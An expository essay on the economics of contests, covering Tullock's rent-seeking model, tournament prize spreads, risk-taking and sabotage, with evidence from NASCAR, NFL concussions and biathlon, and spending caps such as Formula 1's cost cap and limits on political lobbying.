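# Repeated bounded contests and one-shot decisive races as arenas for rivalry

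## What makes a contest bounded or decisive

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals try to improve their chances of winning a prize by spending effort or money they cannot recover. Football leagues, elections, lawsuits, patent races and wars all fit this definition, and economists study them with the same handful of models. The definition does not specify what happens to the losers.

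A contest is bounded if the loser can compete again, and decisive if it can't. Southampton came last in England's Premier League in 2025, with 12 points from 38 matches. The club dropped into the division below and lost a large part of its television income, but in August it began a new season there level on points with every other club. It could hire a new manager and return to the Premier League by winning enough matches. Carthage had no such chance after it lost its third war against Rome in 146 BC, because Roman troops burned the city and sold the survivors into slavery.

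A league season is a *bounded contest*: it recurs, its stakes are limited, all sides accept the adjudicator who rules on it, and it yields a clear result. A war of conquest is close to the opposite, but not every war is. Carthage lost to Rome in 241 BC and recovered well enough to send an army over the Alps a generation later. Classifying a contest therefore requires looking at its terms.

### Prize, effort and stakes

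*An Introduction to Contests* (Beviá and Corchón, 2024) lists the prize and the spending in elections, litigation, wars, lobbying, sports and patent races. In an election, the prize is office and the money goes on campaigns or buying votes. In a war, the prize is resources and the money goes on armies. Economists call the spending *effort*, whatever form it takes. Its defining feature, according to *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024), is that contestants cannot recover it whether they win or lose. In an ordinary auction, losing bidders keep their money.

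The *prize* is what a contestant receives for winning a round. The *stakes* are wider: they are the difference between what a contestant has after winning and what it has after losing, including effects on later rounds. A relegated club misses out on prize money, and it also faces a poorer season to come, in which its best players may leave. (The gap between the winner's and the loser's prize within one round is the prize spread, which affects risk-taking as well as effort.)

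Gordon Tullock, an American economist, proposed in 1980 the model from which much of the field starts. Two rivals compete for a prize worth V to each of them. One spends e₁ and the other e₂, and the first wins with probability

e₁ / (e₁ + e₂),

which is simply its share of the total spending. A rule of this kind, turning efforts into chances of winning, is a *contest success function*. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, gives an intuition for it: effort buys draws from a common pool of possible performances, and the best draw wins. A laboratory that pays for twice as many experiments as its rival is then twice as likely to hit on the best one.

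How much should each side spend? The first rival's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, less what it spends:

V · e₁ / (e₁ + e₂) − e₁.

It should go on spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. Differentiating with respect to e₁ gives the condition

V · e₂ / (e₁ + e₂)² = 1.

The other rival faces the same problem with the labels swapped, so in equilibrium both spend the same amount, e. The condition becomes V/(4e) = 1, so each side spends e = V/4, a quarter of the prize.

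With a prize of 100, each rival spends 25, wins half the time and expects a net gain of 25. Spending 1 more would raise a rival's expected winnings by only 0.98, and spending 1 less would lower them by 1.02. Together the rivals spend half the prize, and in a sense they waste it, since each would have had the same even chance if both had spent a single dollar. If they agreed to spend 10 each, both would expect a net gain of 40. But a rival who secretly spent 22 would win about 69 per cent of the time and expect a net gain of about 47, so somebody would need to enforce the agreement.

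The figure of a quarter depends on this set-up, and the waste can be larger. Corchón's 2007 survey, *The theory of contests*, gives a formula for any number of equal rivals, in which each of n rivals spends (n − 1)V/n². Ten rivals spend 9 per cent of the prize each and 90 per cent between them. The outcome may also respond more sharply to spending than in Tullock's simplest case. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) raise each side's effort to a power R before comparing the two, so a higher R leaves less to luck. Two rivals then spend RV/4 each, and at R = 2 they together spend the full value of the prize. If R is above 2, both would expect a loss if they followed this formula, and either would do better by not competing. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries show that the rivals instead vary their spending at random, and that on average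 their combined spending never exceeds the value of the prize.

Rivals may also value the same prize differently. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) restates the equilibrium for that case. If winning is worth 100 to one side and 50 to the other, the formula gives spending of about 22 and 11, and the side that values the prize more wins two times in three. Both spend less than they would against a rival who valued the prize as much as they do.

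Real people spend somewhat more than the model predicts. Baye and colleagues report an early laboratory test with an $8 prize in which players were predicted to spend $2 each and spent $2.24 on average. Later experiments with the same kind of lottery usually found overspending too. Chowdhury and colleagues list several explanations, including the joy of winning and a wish to do better than the other players. Such motives help explain why rivalry over rank, where only one contestant can come first, does not end however rich everyone becomes.

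The model has a single round and takes V as given. Rivals each spend a quarter of V whether they are fighting over a trophy or for survival, and only V differs between the two cases. The model also does not cover what the loser does afterwards. The four properties of a bounded contest fill these gaps.

### The four properties

A contest has *recurrence* if the same rivals can expect to meet again for a prize of the same kind. It has *capped stakes* if what a contestant can win or lose in one round has a limit, known beforehand, that leaves the loser able to carry on. It has an *accepted adjudicator* if the contestants accept the rulings of some person or body on who won and who broke the rules. It has a *clear result* if everyone who knows the facts would name the same winner.

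The last two are easy to confuse. A checkmate is clear without an umpire, but judges decide a figure-skating title, and a spectator with a good view may honestly disagree with them.

Most contests have some of the properties and lack others. The table sets five hard cases between the two that opened the discussion.

| Contest | Recurrence | Capped stakes | Accepted adjudicator | Clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
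| League season | Yes | Yes | Yes: referees and the league | Yes |
| Election | Yes | Yes, where a constitution binds the winner | Usually: election officials and courts | Usually |
| Single Olympic final | No, for most finalists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duel | No | No | Partly: the seconds | Yes |
| Patent race | Yes, over new inventions | Usually: patents expire | Yes: patent office and courts | Often not |
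| Recurring border wars | Yes | Only by mutual restraint | No | Rarely |
| War of conquest | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The Olympic Games are held every four years, but a sprinter who finishes fourth may never reach another final, so for her the contest may happen only once. Duellists had seconds, friends who agreed the terms and could stop the fight, but each second was allied with one of the duellists. Patent races recur for a large drug company with many projects, but a start-up with one project may not survive to enter another race.

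Patents also show that a contest can have a respected judge and still no clear winner. Alexander Graham Bell faced 600 lawsuits over his telephone patent, according to *An Introduction to Contests*. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, a study of the German sociologist, distinguishes three main ways for a conflict to end: victory, compromise and conciliation. Only victory produces a winner. Border wars are even less clear than patent disputes, because a ceasefire on roughly the old line lets both governments claim victory.

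The properties are independent if each can be missing while the other three hold. The Olympic final lacks only recurrence, and the patent race between large firms lacks only a clear result. A no-limit poker game in a licensed card room lacks only a cap on stakes. It runs every night, the house settles disputes, and the players turn their cards face up, but a player can bet his life savings.

The best example of a bounded contest without an adjudicator is hypothetical. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), the political scientist Adam Przeworski supposes that a coin toss decides which of two parties governs. The winner may take what it likes up to a constitutional limit, and must toss again when its term ends. No outside force makes either party obey. Przeworski argues that both may still do so, the loser because it has a good enough chance of a good enough prize in later rounds,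 and the winner because refusing to toss again would provoke violent resistance. The example works partly because nobody can dispute how the coin landed. In an actual election, someone has to count the ballots, and a party that distrusts the counter can reject the count, so elections depend much more on an adjudicator.

### Three tests of safety

The four properties describe how a contest works. Three tests of its consequences help determine whether it absorbs rivalry safely.

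One test is whether the losers accept the result and return for the next round. Elections have a mixed record on this test. A losing candidate or party rejected the outcome in almost 20 per cent of elections between 2020 and 2024, according to *Global State of Democracy* (2024) by International IDEA, an intergovernmental institute that supports elections. Opposition parties boycotted one in ten elections over about the same period, according to a Khaleej Times report on the same research. Rejecting a result is a separate failure from boycotting, because a party that rejects one result can still stand in the next election.

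Both figures include some losers with good reason to reject the result. In Venezuela in 2024, the opposition candidate, Edmundo González Urrutia, contested Nicolás Maduro's re-election and went into exile, and the United States, the European Union and several Latin American countries also refused to recognise the result. A loser who rejects a doubtful count is pointing to a fault in the adjudicator. By contrast, Flávio Bolsonaro lost Brazil's 2026 presidential election and called it stolen, which Journal of Democracy's *Why Latin America's Losers Won't Concede* (2026) treats as part of a regional habit of disputing free and fair votes. So a contest can have all four properties on paper and still fail this test if enough of the losers reject the adjudicator.

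Another test is whether *the costs stay with the contestants*. Tullock's model assumes they do. Suppose every dollar a contestant spends also does a dollar's worth of damage to bystanders. The damage doesn't affect the contestant's own payoff, so each side still spends V/4, but the total cost of the contest rises from half the prize to all of it. Similarly, a border war can be bounded for the two governments fighting it but ruinous for farmers along the frontier.

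Contests can also benefit outsiders. Corchón distinguishes contests that produce nothing of value to society, such as a fight for monopoly rights, from those that produce something useful, such as research. A planner concerned with general welfare would stop many contests of the first kind and might subsidise the second. A patent race may waste much effort on duplicated work but still give the public a drug years sooner.

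The remaining test is whether the rivals *continue the quarrel by other means*. Bell's competitors moved from the laboratory to the courts, a mild case because the courts are also a bounded arena. A worse case is the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups and had them compete for prizes in a tournament of games. The boys burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins, even though adults ran the tournament, the prizes were small and the results were clear.

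It is unclear how far that finding generalises. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the experiment as uncontrolled and cite alongside it a controlled laboratory study from 2016, in which groups competed under real identities, invented ones or none. Real identities, but not invented ones, played a crucial part in starting and intensifying conflict. The most likely interpretation is that conflict spreads beyond a contest mostly when the two sides already have something else to fight about. If so, a well-run arena can contain the rivalry over the prize without affecting the older grievance.

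The tests do not correspond exactly to the properties. A single Olympic final lacks recurrence, but it usually passes all three tests. The loss is permanent, but it is small enough to tolerate because a beaten finalist has other things to do with her life.

### Decisive races

A *decisive race* is a contest held once, whose winner gains an advantage that the losers cannot later reverse. An Olympic final may happen only once for an athlete, but it is not a decisive race, because the gold medal gives the winner no power over the other finalists. A series of rounds can also become decisive if winning one round makes it easier to win the next, an effect called carry-over. Rome took Sicily from Carthage after their first war, then Spain and most of the Carthaginian fleet after their second, which left Carthage with little to defend itself in the third.

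"Cannot later reverse" needs a time period. Poland disappeared from the map in 1795 and came back in 1918, so its defeat was reversible in the long run, but by then everyone who had fought to prevent it was dead. To predict how rivals will behave, we need to know whether they expect a loss to last through any period they care about.

The same terms apply to the competition to build *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. A race to build such AI is decisive if the first to build it can keep everyone else from catching up, and AI could be transformative without giving its builder that power.

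## How the size of the prize drives effort, risk and foul play

The case for capping stakes depends on what contestants do when the prize grows. In Tullock's model, they respond only by spending more. Real contestants can also take risks, obstruct rivals or cheat, and a bigger prize makes all of these more tempting.

### Effort and the prize spread

The standard model of prizes and effort comes from the study of office careers. When a company promotes a vice-president to president, her salary may triple in a day, though her skills haven't changed. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explained the jump as a prize, which is high partly because it makes everyone below her work harder in the hope of winning it.

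Their model has two workers. Each worker's output is effort plus luck:

q = e + ε.

The employer fixes two prizes in advance, W₁ for the worker who produces more and W₂ for the other. The prizes depend only on rank, not on the margin of victory. Effort e costs a worker c(e), and each additional unit costs more than the one before.

The first worker wins if her lead in effort is larger than the other's advantage in luck. Write G(x) for the probability that this advantage is smaller than x. Her chance of winning is then G(e₁ − e₂), and her expected payoff is

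W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) · G(e₁ − e₂) − c(e₁).

In other words, she gets the loser's prize for certain and competes for the difference. She should add effort until one more unit costs exactly as much as it adds to her expected winnings. The other worker faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both work equally hard, and for each of them

c′(e) = g(0) · (W₁ − W₂).

The left side is the cost of one more unit of effort. On the right, g(0) is how much that unit raises a worker's chance of winning when the two workers are level, and W₁ − W₂ is the prize spread. For a given spread, the size of the prizes affects only whether the workers enter the contest.

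Suppose effort costs e² dollars, so that c′(e) = 2e, and one more unit of effort adds two percentage points to the chance of winning, so that g(0) = 0.02. (If luck follows a normal distribution, the difference between the two workers' luck has a standard deviation of about 20 units.) The employer has $2,000 in prize money. If the winner gets $1,500 and the loser $500, the spread is $1,000, and solving 2e = 0.02 × 1,000 gives an effort of 10. Giving the winner all of the money doubles the spread to $2,000.

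| Winner's and loser's prize | Spread | Effort of each | Cost of that effort | Chance of winning | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 and $500 | $1,000 | 10 | $100 | 50% | $900 |
| $2,000 and $0 | $2,000 | 20 | $400 | 50% | $600 |

Doubling the spread doubles effort and quadruples its cost, but neither worker becomes more likely to win. The employer pays out the same $2,000 and gets twice the output. Each worker's ten extra units cost $300 in effort, so the change is worthwhile overall only if those units are worth more than $30 each.

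Lazear and Rosen argued that competition between employers limits the spread between the winner's and loser's prizes, because workers whose firm drives them too hard will move to one with a smaller spread. In a war, no employer sets the spread, and the people caught up in it usually can't leave for a less severe contest.

Luck weakens the incentive to work. If luck varies twice as much, g(0) halves and so does effort, and the employer has to double the spread between prizes to restore it. But Lazear and Rosen also write that "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor." In their model, if there were too little luck, a worker slightly ahead would be almost certain to win, so each would keep edging past the other until one of them did better by giving up.

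### Riskier strategies

Lazear and Rosen assumed that contestants cannot choose how much luck affects their results. Inventors can, by picking a proven design or a new one. At the Rainhill Trials of 1829, which the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held to find a locomotive, one entry was powered by a horse. Another, *Novelty*, was the world's first tank locomotive and could have beaten every other entry or failed badly. *Rocket*, a steam engine with several recent innovations, won.

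In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) use the trials to introduce a model in which contestants choose both their effort and a gamble to add to it. The gamble can take any form, provided it adds nothing to output on average and output never falls below zero. The organiser divides a fixed purse by rank, with nothing for last place. If each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the one before, average effort is the same however the organiser divides the purse, and a more unequal division only makes the results more variable.

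Suppose three contestants each produce 10 units on average. If the top two share the purse equally, the paper's formula gives outputs between 0 and 15. If the winner takes everything, outputs range from 0 to 30, and the chance that a contestant produces less than 2.5 units rises from about 9 per cent to about 29 per cent. Second place then pays no more than last, so a contestant heading for second loses nothing by gambling on first.

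This result concerns how a fixed purse is divided. A larger purse still increases effort. With the quadratic cost used above, doubling the purse raises each contestant's effort by about 41 per cent and widens the range of outputs in the same proportion.

The extra variability wasn't a problem for the railway, which needed only one good engine and could ignore the failures. A health service that ran a contest between its hospitals would have to accept the worst results as well as the best. Kim and colleagues note that an organiser who dislikes variable results may prefer to divide the prizes more evenly, even where a winner-take-all prize would bring more effort.

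Contestants can also take risks by rushing. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) models a contest in which working faster produces more output but also more mistakes, and the two effects cancel out on average. Hurrying beyond a comfortable pace therefore adds risk and strain without improving the average result, but contestants do it anyway. When contestants are equal, the incentive to speed up at any given pace is proportional to the prize and to ((n − 1)/n)², where n is the number of contestants. That factor is 0.25 for two contestants and 0.81 for ten, so the same prize creates more than three times as much pressure to rush in the larger field.

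Gürtler and colleagues tested the model on biathlon, in which athletes ski several laps and stop between them to shoot at targets. Athletes with rivals close by skied faster just before the last shooting stop, and faster skiing led to more missed shots. The finding held when the researchers controlled for how much each athlete liked risk, as measured by a survey. The test varied how close the competition was, not the size of the prize, so it supports only part of the model.

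### Sabotage and cheating

When only rank counts, reducing a rival's output by one unit helps a contestant as much as producing one more unit. A wider gap between the winner's and loser's prizes therefore encourages sabotage as well as effort. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that a firm that pays workers according to their relative performance should narrow the differences in their pay somewhat to reduce uncooperative behaviour.

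The two-worker example illustrates how much compression might be needed. If each unit of output is worth $20 and sabotage is impossible, the best spread is $1,000. Now suppose each worker can also destroy s units of the other's output at a personal cost of 2s² dollars, twice the cost of producing s units. With a $1,000 spread, each worker produces 10 units and destroys 5. The 5 units that survive per worker are worth $100, but production and sabotage cost each worker $150. When sabotage is possible, the best spread falls to about $333.

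Cheating resembles a risky strategy because it improves performance now but may bring a large loss later. Gürtler and colleagues give the example of a researcher without a permanent post who drops inconvenient data to get a publishable result. They cite a study in which about one in 12 doctoral students admitted they would publish fraudulent results if it helped them get ahead.

In the two-worker example, suppose a trick adds 10 units to a cheat's apparent output. Against an honest rival, it raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 69 per cent, which is worth $191 if the spread is $1,000 and $383 if it is $2,000. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten and fine those they catch $3,000, the expected fine is $300. Both workers then stay honest at the smaller spread and cheat at the larger one. When both cheat, each again wins half the time but is on average $300 worse off. To keep them honest,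 the employer would have to raise the fine, or the chance of catching a cheat, along with the spread.

### Prize money and danger in motor racing

Sport is a good place to test these predictions because prizes are public and results are easy to measure. Much of the evidence comes from NASCAR, the leading American stock-car series, whose prize money has varied from race to race.

Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 44 drivers over 28 races of the 1990 season. They measured the prize spread as the gap between the average prize of the top 20 finishers and that of everyone else, which ranged from about $8,000 to $22,000. They compared each driver's results across races to control for lasting differences in talent and equipment. Drivers performed better when the spread was larger, but nearly all of the improvement came below the average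 spread of $11,400.

The performance measure combined a driver's finishing position with the winner's speed, which makes the result hard to interpret. When one driver gains a place, another loses one, so a bigger prize spread can improve the whole field's scores mainly by making races faster. But the races that paid more may have been faster for other reasons.

Becker and Huselid measured danger by counting the laps that drivers completed under caution, when officials slow the field and ban overtaking, usually after a crash. Across all 28 races, caution laps were not linked to the prize spread. But when the spread was more than one standard deviation above average, each additional $1,000 was associated with over 10 per cent more caution laps. Below that level, drivers seemed to become more careful as the spread increased.

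The evidence for the dangerous effect is thin because the estimate depends on at most three races, the only ones with a spread above $13,000. The estimate also shrank considerably when Becker and Huselid added the season's opening race at Daytona, which they had left out because its purse was so much larger than the others'. They warned readers to treat the safety results very cautiously.

The link between prizes and effort has better support. Humphreys and Frick (2019), in *Prize Structure and Performance*, studied all 1,114 NASCAR races from 1975 to 2009, using the winner's average speed as their measure of effort. They adjusted for the season, the week, the number of entrants, and the length and shape of the track. When the prize spread was about one standard deviation larger, the winner's average speed was about 2.5 miles per hour higher. That is roughly 2 per cent of the average winning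 speed, which was somewhere around 120 miles per hour.

With so many races, chance is an unlikely explanation. But promoters set the purses, and a famous race may attract both more prize money and better-prepared cars. The winner would then go faster even if nobody cared about the money. Humphreys and Frick treated caution flags as something that slows a race down rather than as a measure of danger, though they acknowledged that drivers who try harder may cause more of them.

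In *Exploring the Incentive Structure of NASCAR Events*, by contrast, Azevedo and Crooker (2008) studied about three decades of races and found no statistical evidence that dividing prize money more evenly affected how people drove. They argued that bonus points and other awards can make drivers just as aggressive as a purse weighted towards the top finishers would.

The two findings may be compatible, because the prize spread in any one race was only part of what a driver had at stake. Jimmie Johnson won $7.6 million in individual races in 2007, according to Humphreys and Frick, and another $7.3 million for winning the season's points competition. Sponsors also paid to put their logos on the cars. Changing the prize spread in one race could therefore have made the winner slightly faster without making anyone noticeably more reckless. Still, Azevedo and Crooker's result counts against the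 idea that a wider prize spread alone makes racing dangerous.

A driver's position in the rankings is also at stake. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, examined crashes from 1990 to 2003 and found that drivers crashed more often when rivals just below them in the rankings threatened to take their place. This threat had a stronger effect than the chance to overtake someone above. This suggests that fear of losing rank can encourage risk at least as much as hope of a prize, although a driver who is losing form might both crash more and have rivals closing in.

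NASCAR's title play-offs offer a test with larger stakes. From 2004, the top ten drivers competed for the championship over the last ten races of the season, known as the Chase, while the rest raced alongside them. *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (O'Roark, Wood and Demblowski, 2012) found more accidents in Chase races than in others, but the increase was spread across all the drivers, including those who could no longer win the title. If the title had caused the extra risk-taking, the contenders should have accounted for most of it.

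Perhaps the contenders drove recklessly and caught other drivers up in their crashes, which can involve many cars. Or the tracks used late in the season may be more dangerous whatever the stakes. Comparing Chase races with other races can't settle which explanation is right. The pattern also may not have lasted. A later season-by-season count in Building Speed's *Which NASCAR Tracks Are Most Accident Prone?* (2019) shows no sign of more accidents in the play-offs, though it doesn't adjust for tracks. The same website's *Counting Accidents* (2022) recommends scepticism about accident statistics in general until someone watches the races and codes what happened.

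### Concussions in American football

The stakes of an ordinary game in the National Football League (NFL) depend on the results of earlier games, so a match in December may decide a team's season or mean almost nothing. Because nobody sets these stakes, football is a better test of how stakes affect behavior than motor racing, where the promoter of a famous race can offer more money.

Cisyk and Courty (2024), in *Sports injuries and game stakes*, found that teams were 24 percentage points more likely to suffer concussions in games where a win would secure a play-off place. They compared concussions with how much winning each game would change a team's chance of reaching the play-offs. Their data, released in an *ECIN Replication Package* (2023), cover regular-season games from 2012 to 2015, except each team's last game of the season and games at neutral venues.

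That is a very large effect, given that a team suffered about one concussion every three games in the later weeks of those seasons. Players do not choose which games will turn out to matter, so this is some evidence that stakes cause injuries. It is weaker evidence that players deliberately take more risks. Coaches may use their best players longer in crucial games, or medical staff may watch more closely and miss fewer concussions.

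*The Effect of Game Importance on Concussion Incidence* (Hannah, Dreher and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of the same four seasons, found no effect. It used the same public record of concussions but looked only at weeks 13 to 16. Games averaged 0.65 concussions when at least one team's play-off fate was still open, and 0.62 when both teams' were settled. The number of plays mattered more. Ten extra plays were associated with 0.16 more concussions per game.

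But only 27 of the 256 games in that study had nothing at stake for either team, so the true difference could have been as large as 0.3 concussions per game in either direction. Hannah and colleagues also found no significant difference in games that a team had to win to avoid elimination, but there were only 65 of those. Cisyk and Courty graded games by how much a win would change a team's chances, and their data cover nearly the whole regular season instead of four weeks. That gave them a better chance of detecting an effect, although their result needs repeating in other seasons and sports.

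### Risk under good referees

Charles River Associates' *Sports injuries and game stakes* (2023), a summary of the research from the consulting firm where Cisyk works, describes massive investment in detecting and preventing NFL injuries, and strict rules on reporting them. Why would higher stakes lead to more injuries despite these measures?

In a simple model from *An economic approach to sports injury policies* (Cisyk and Courty, 2022), two athletes each choose low, medium or high risk. Suppose that moving from low to medium risk adds 30 to an athlete's expected winnings, moving from medium to high adds another 10, and each move adds 15 to the expected cost of injury. Both athletes then choose medium risk. They would be better off if both chose low risk, since each would win just as often and suffer fewer injuries, but either could then gain by taking more risk.

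If the prize doubles, the two moves are worth 60 and 20, while the loss from injury is still 15 a move. Both athletes therefore choose high risk, but neither wins more often than before.

A league can respond by discouraging risk. Return-to-play rules, for example, keep a player with a suspected concussion out of the game until a doctor has examined him, so an injury means lost playing time as well as pain. At the original stakes, an added penalty of 15 on each move is enough to bring both athletes down to low risk. With the prize doubled, the same penalty brings them down only to medium risk, and low risk requires an added penalty of 45. Cisyk and Courty also conclude that return-to-play rules are less effective in high-stakes games. They add that athletes under-report their injuries to avoid long absences, which weakens the rules further.

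Other safety measures reduce the harm athletes can expect from taking risks. Cisyk and Courty cite evidence that Formula One drivers took more risks as their cars became safer. Better medical treatment can also encourage risk-taking, because an athlete who expects to recover quickly has less reason to hold back.

Larger stakes therefore tend to increase danger as well as effort, even when the referees are competent and honest. The field evidence is firmer for effort than for danger, but in the model, penalties that work for a small prize can fail for a large one, so good refereeing alone may not be enough. The model also assumes that athletes bear all the harm from their own injuries. If half of that harm fell on bystanders, each athlete would count it as 7.5 a move instead of 15, and both would choose high risk even at the original stakes.

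## Caps on what rivals may spend or win

Large stakes can make contestants reckless even under good referees, so an organiser may want to limit the prize or the spending. A *prize cap* limits what winning is worth, as a constitution does when it restricts what a new government may do. A *spending cap* limits what rivals may spend or use trying to win, as campaign finance laws do.

In Tullock's model, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize. If an organiser cuts the prize from 100 to 40, each rival cuts its spending from 25 to 10. Nobody has to inspect the rivals' accounts, because each now wants to spend only 10.

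A spending cap leaves the prize at 100. A cap of 30 has no effect, since neither rival wanted to spend more than 25. A cap of 10 reduces spending as much as the smaller prize did, but either rival could now gain nearly 7 by secretly overspending, so an expected fine of 7 is enough to deter both. If the prize doubles to 200 and the cap stays at 10, the gain from cheating rises to about 31, so the same cap needs much stronger enforcement.

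The rivals would prefer the spending cap, which leaves each with an expected net gain of 40, compared with 10 under the smaller prize. But an organiser can narrow the gap between the prizes without withholding any money. If the winner gets 70 and the loser 30, each rival again spends 10 and expects a net gain of 40, and neither has any reason to cheat. However, organisers seldom control everything that winning brings. A racing series can share its television income more evenly, but sponsors will still pay the champion more.

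### Agreements to spend less

In *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), the economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook described deals between rivals to limit their spending as *positional arms control agreements*. When rewards depend on rank, one contestant can rise only if another falls. If all of them cut their spending by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same and they keep the savings. But no contestant will cut alone, because it would lose its place.

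Parents face this problem when they delay a child's first year of school so that he will be bigger than his classmates. If they all do it, every child starts a year late and the same children are still the biggest. A fixed starting age solves the problem without requiring the parents to meet and agree.

Such deals are good for society only if the spending was largely wasted, and they work best for evenly matched rivals. In the earlier example, the two sides value the prize at 100 and 50, and the keener side wins two times in three. If a cap limits each side's spending to 10, each wins half the time. The keener side's expected net gain falls from about 44 to 40, while the other's rises from about 6 to 15. Their combined gain rises, but the keener side has a reason to vote against the cap.

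### Formula 1's cost cap

Formula 1 has had a positional arms control agreement since 2021, in the form of a cap on team spending. Its teams develop their own cars, so a richer team can try more designs and build better parts. Barretto's *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* says the cap is meant to make the championship more competitive and keep the teams financially stable in the long term. Hunt's *Breaking the "Cost Cap Trap"* (2026) says the teams finally accepted it because they feared that Covid-19 would kill the sport.

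*Section D* (2026), the current rules from motor sport's world governing body, the FIA, limits each team's spending to $215 million a year, plus $1.8 million for every race beyond 24. The limit covers developing, building, testing and racing the cars. It excludes marketing, property costs, and the pay of the drivers and the team's three other best-paid people.

The new cap is $80 million higher than the 2025 limit, but the increase makes it look looser than it is. Part of the increase makes up for inflation since 2021. Motor Sport's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?* adds that some previously exempt costs were due to come under the cap. Federico Lodi, the FIA's financial regulations director, told RacingNews365 that the change would have little practical effect on the teams.

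Enforcing the cap takes a lot of accounting. Each team sends the FIA its figures with a report from an outside auditor, and the team principal, chief executive, finance chief and technical director all sign declarations that the figures are accurate. The team must keep its records, including emails, for five years. It must also count racing costs that its sister companies pay, so it can't hide spending elsewhere in the group. Rival teams can file complaints, and a panel of independent judges hears the serious cases.

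Red Bull reported costs of £114.3 million for 2021, the first full year of the cap, against a limit of £118.0 million. The FIA found that the team had wrongly left out or adjusted £5.6 million, on items ranging from catering to the use of engines, and had therefore overspent by £1.86 million, or 1.6 per cent. Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty* shows that most of the overspend came from the handling of a tax credit. If the team had treated the credit correctly, it would have exceeded the cap by only 0.37 per cent. The FIA found no evidence of bad faith.

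Red Bull accepted a fine of $7 million, roughly three times the overspend. Motor Sport's *Red Bull hit with $7m fine and reduced aero testing* notes that the fine did not count against the team's cap, so it took nothing from the budget for the next car. The FIA also cut Red Bull's allowance of wind-tunnel time and computer simulation by 10 per cent for a year, which did affect the next car. A negotiated settlement could not include a points deduction, and Max Verstappen, Red Bull's lead driver, kept the 2021 drivers' title.

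All ten teams complied in 2022 and 2023. In the review of 2025, the FIA found that Williams had overspent by £627,000, or 0.48 per cent, because it had misclassified the cost of changing its company structure. Williams received a fine and a 1.5 per cent cut in testing, as Formula 1's *FIA confirm Williams' minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach* reports. The FIA has also lowered the upper limit for a minor breach from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, or $4.3 million at the current cap. If the judges find that a team has overspent by more than that, they must deduct points from it in the constructors' championship, the competition between teams.

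The teams' finances have improved. Hunt cites valuations that put their combined worth above $50 billion in November 2026, about three times the 2023 figure. The cap probably explains only part of this improvement, because the sport was also becoming more popular. It's less clear whether the cap has made the racing closer.

### When a cap raises spending

A spending cap can also make rivals spend more. Che and Gale showed this in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) for two lobbyists who want the same favour from a politician. In their model, unlike Tullock's, the side that spends more always wins. Economists call this an *all-pay auction* because the loser pays its bid too.

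Suppose again that the favourite values the prize at 100 and the weaker side values it at 50. The weaker side will never spend more than 50, so the favourite could guarantee a win by spending slightly more than that. This threat discourages the weaker side, which spends nothing half the time, so the favourite can usually win for less. A cap of 24 removes the threat because the weaker side can now match anything the favourite spends. An even chance of winning is worth 25 to the weaker side and 50 to the favourite, so both spend up to the cap.

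The table compares this case with Tullock's contest, using the same two rivals.

| Cap on each side | Total spending in Tullock's contest | Favourite wins | Total spending if the top spender always wins | Favourite wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 67% | 37.5 | 75% |
| 24 | 33.3 | 67% | 48 | 50% |
| 20 | 31.6 | 63% | 40 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 50% |

In the all-pay auction, a cap reduces total spending only if it is below 18.75. An organiser who doesn't know what the prize is worth to each side cannot calculate that figure. In Tullock's contest, a cap never raises the total for these two rivals, because the favourite cannot guarantee a win and so cannot scare the other side off. Che and Gale's warning therefore matters most where rivals are unequal and the bigger spender is sure to win. They suggest that it could also apply to research, where limiting what each firm spends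 might increase total spending and bring an invention sooner.

A cap can also attract new contestants. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* predicts that a moderate limit on contributions strengthens each lobby's bargaining position with the politician, so lobbies gain more from lobbying and more of them form. It also reports evidence from US states consistent with this prediction.

Che and Gale assumed that nobody can exceed the cap, but many real caps only make extra spending more expensive. In their reply to Che and Gale's paper, also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Kaplan and Wettstein give the example of American baseball, where a club could exceed the league's payroll limit if it paid a luxury tax in proportion to the excess. Formula 1's penalties are harder to treat as a price because they can include the loss of testing time and points.

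Kaplan and Wettstein show that a soft cap of this kind reduces what contestants spend on winning but not their total cost. For instance, a tax that doubled the cost of every dollar of payroll would halve payrolls. Including the tax, the clubs would pay as much as before, and each would have the same chance of winning. But the league could put the tax revenue to better use.

These conclusions change if the politician prefers one side's policy. Pastine and Pastine (2008), in *Politician Preferences, Law-Abiding Lobbyists and Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that tightening a strict cap then always reduces total contributions. Pastine and Pastine (2009), in *Caps on Political Contributions, Monetary Penalties and Politician Preferences*, found that tightening a cap can raise total contributions when lobbyists can exceed it by paying a fine. This pattern is roughly the opposite of the one with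 a neutral politician. So it is unwise to predict a cap's effect on total spending without knowing who judges the contest and how strictly the cap is enforced.

### Limits that protect the leader

Voters often have a favourite too. In 2008, 94 per cent of the members of the US House of Representatives who sought re-election won. *Incumbency advantage and political campaign spending limits* (Pastine and Pastine, 2012) shows that spending limits can hurt challengers. Supporters of limits argue that they help challengers, who usually find it harder to raise money.

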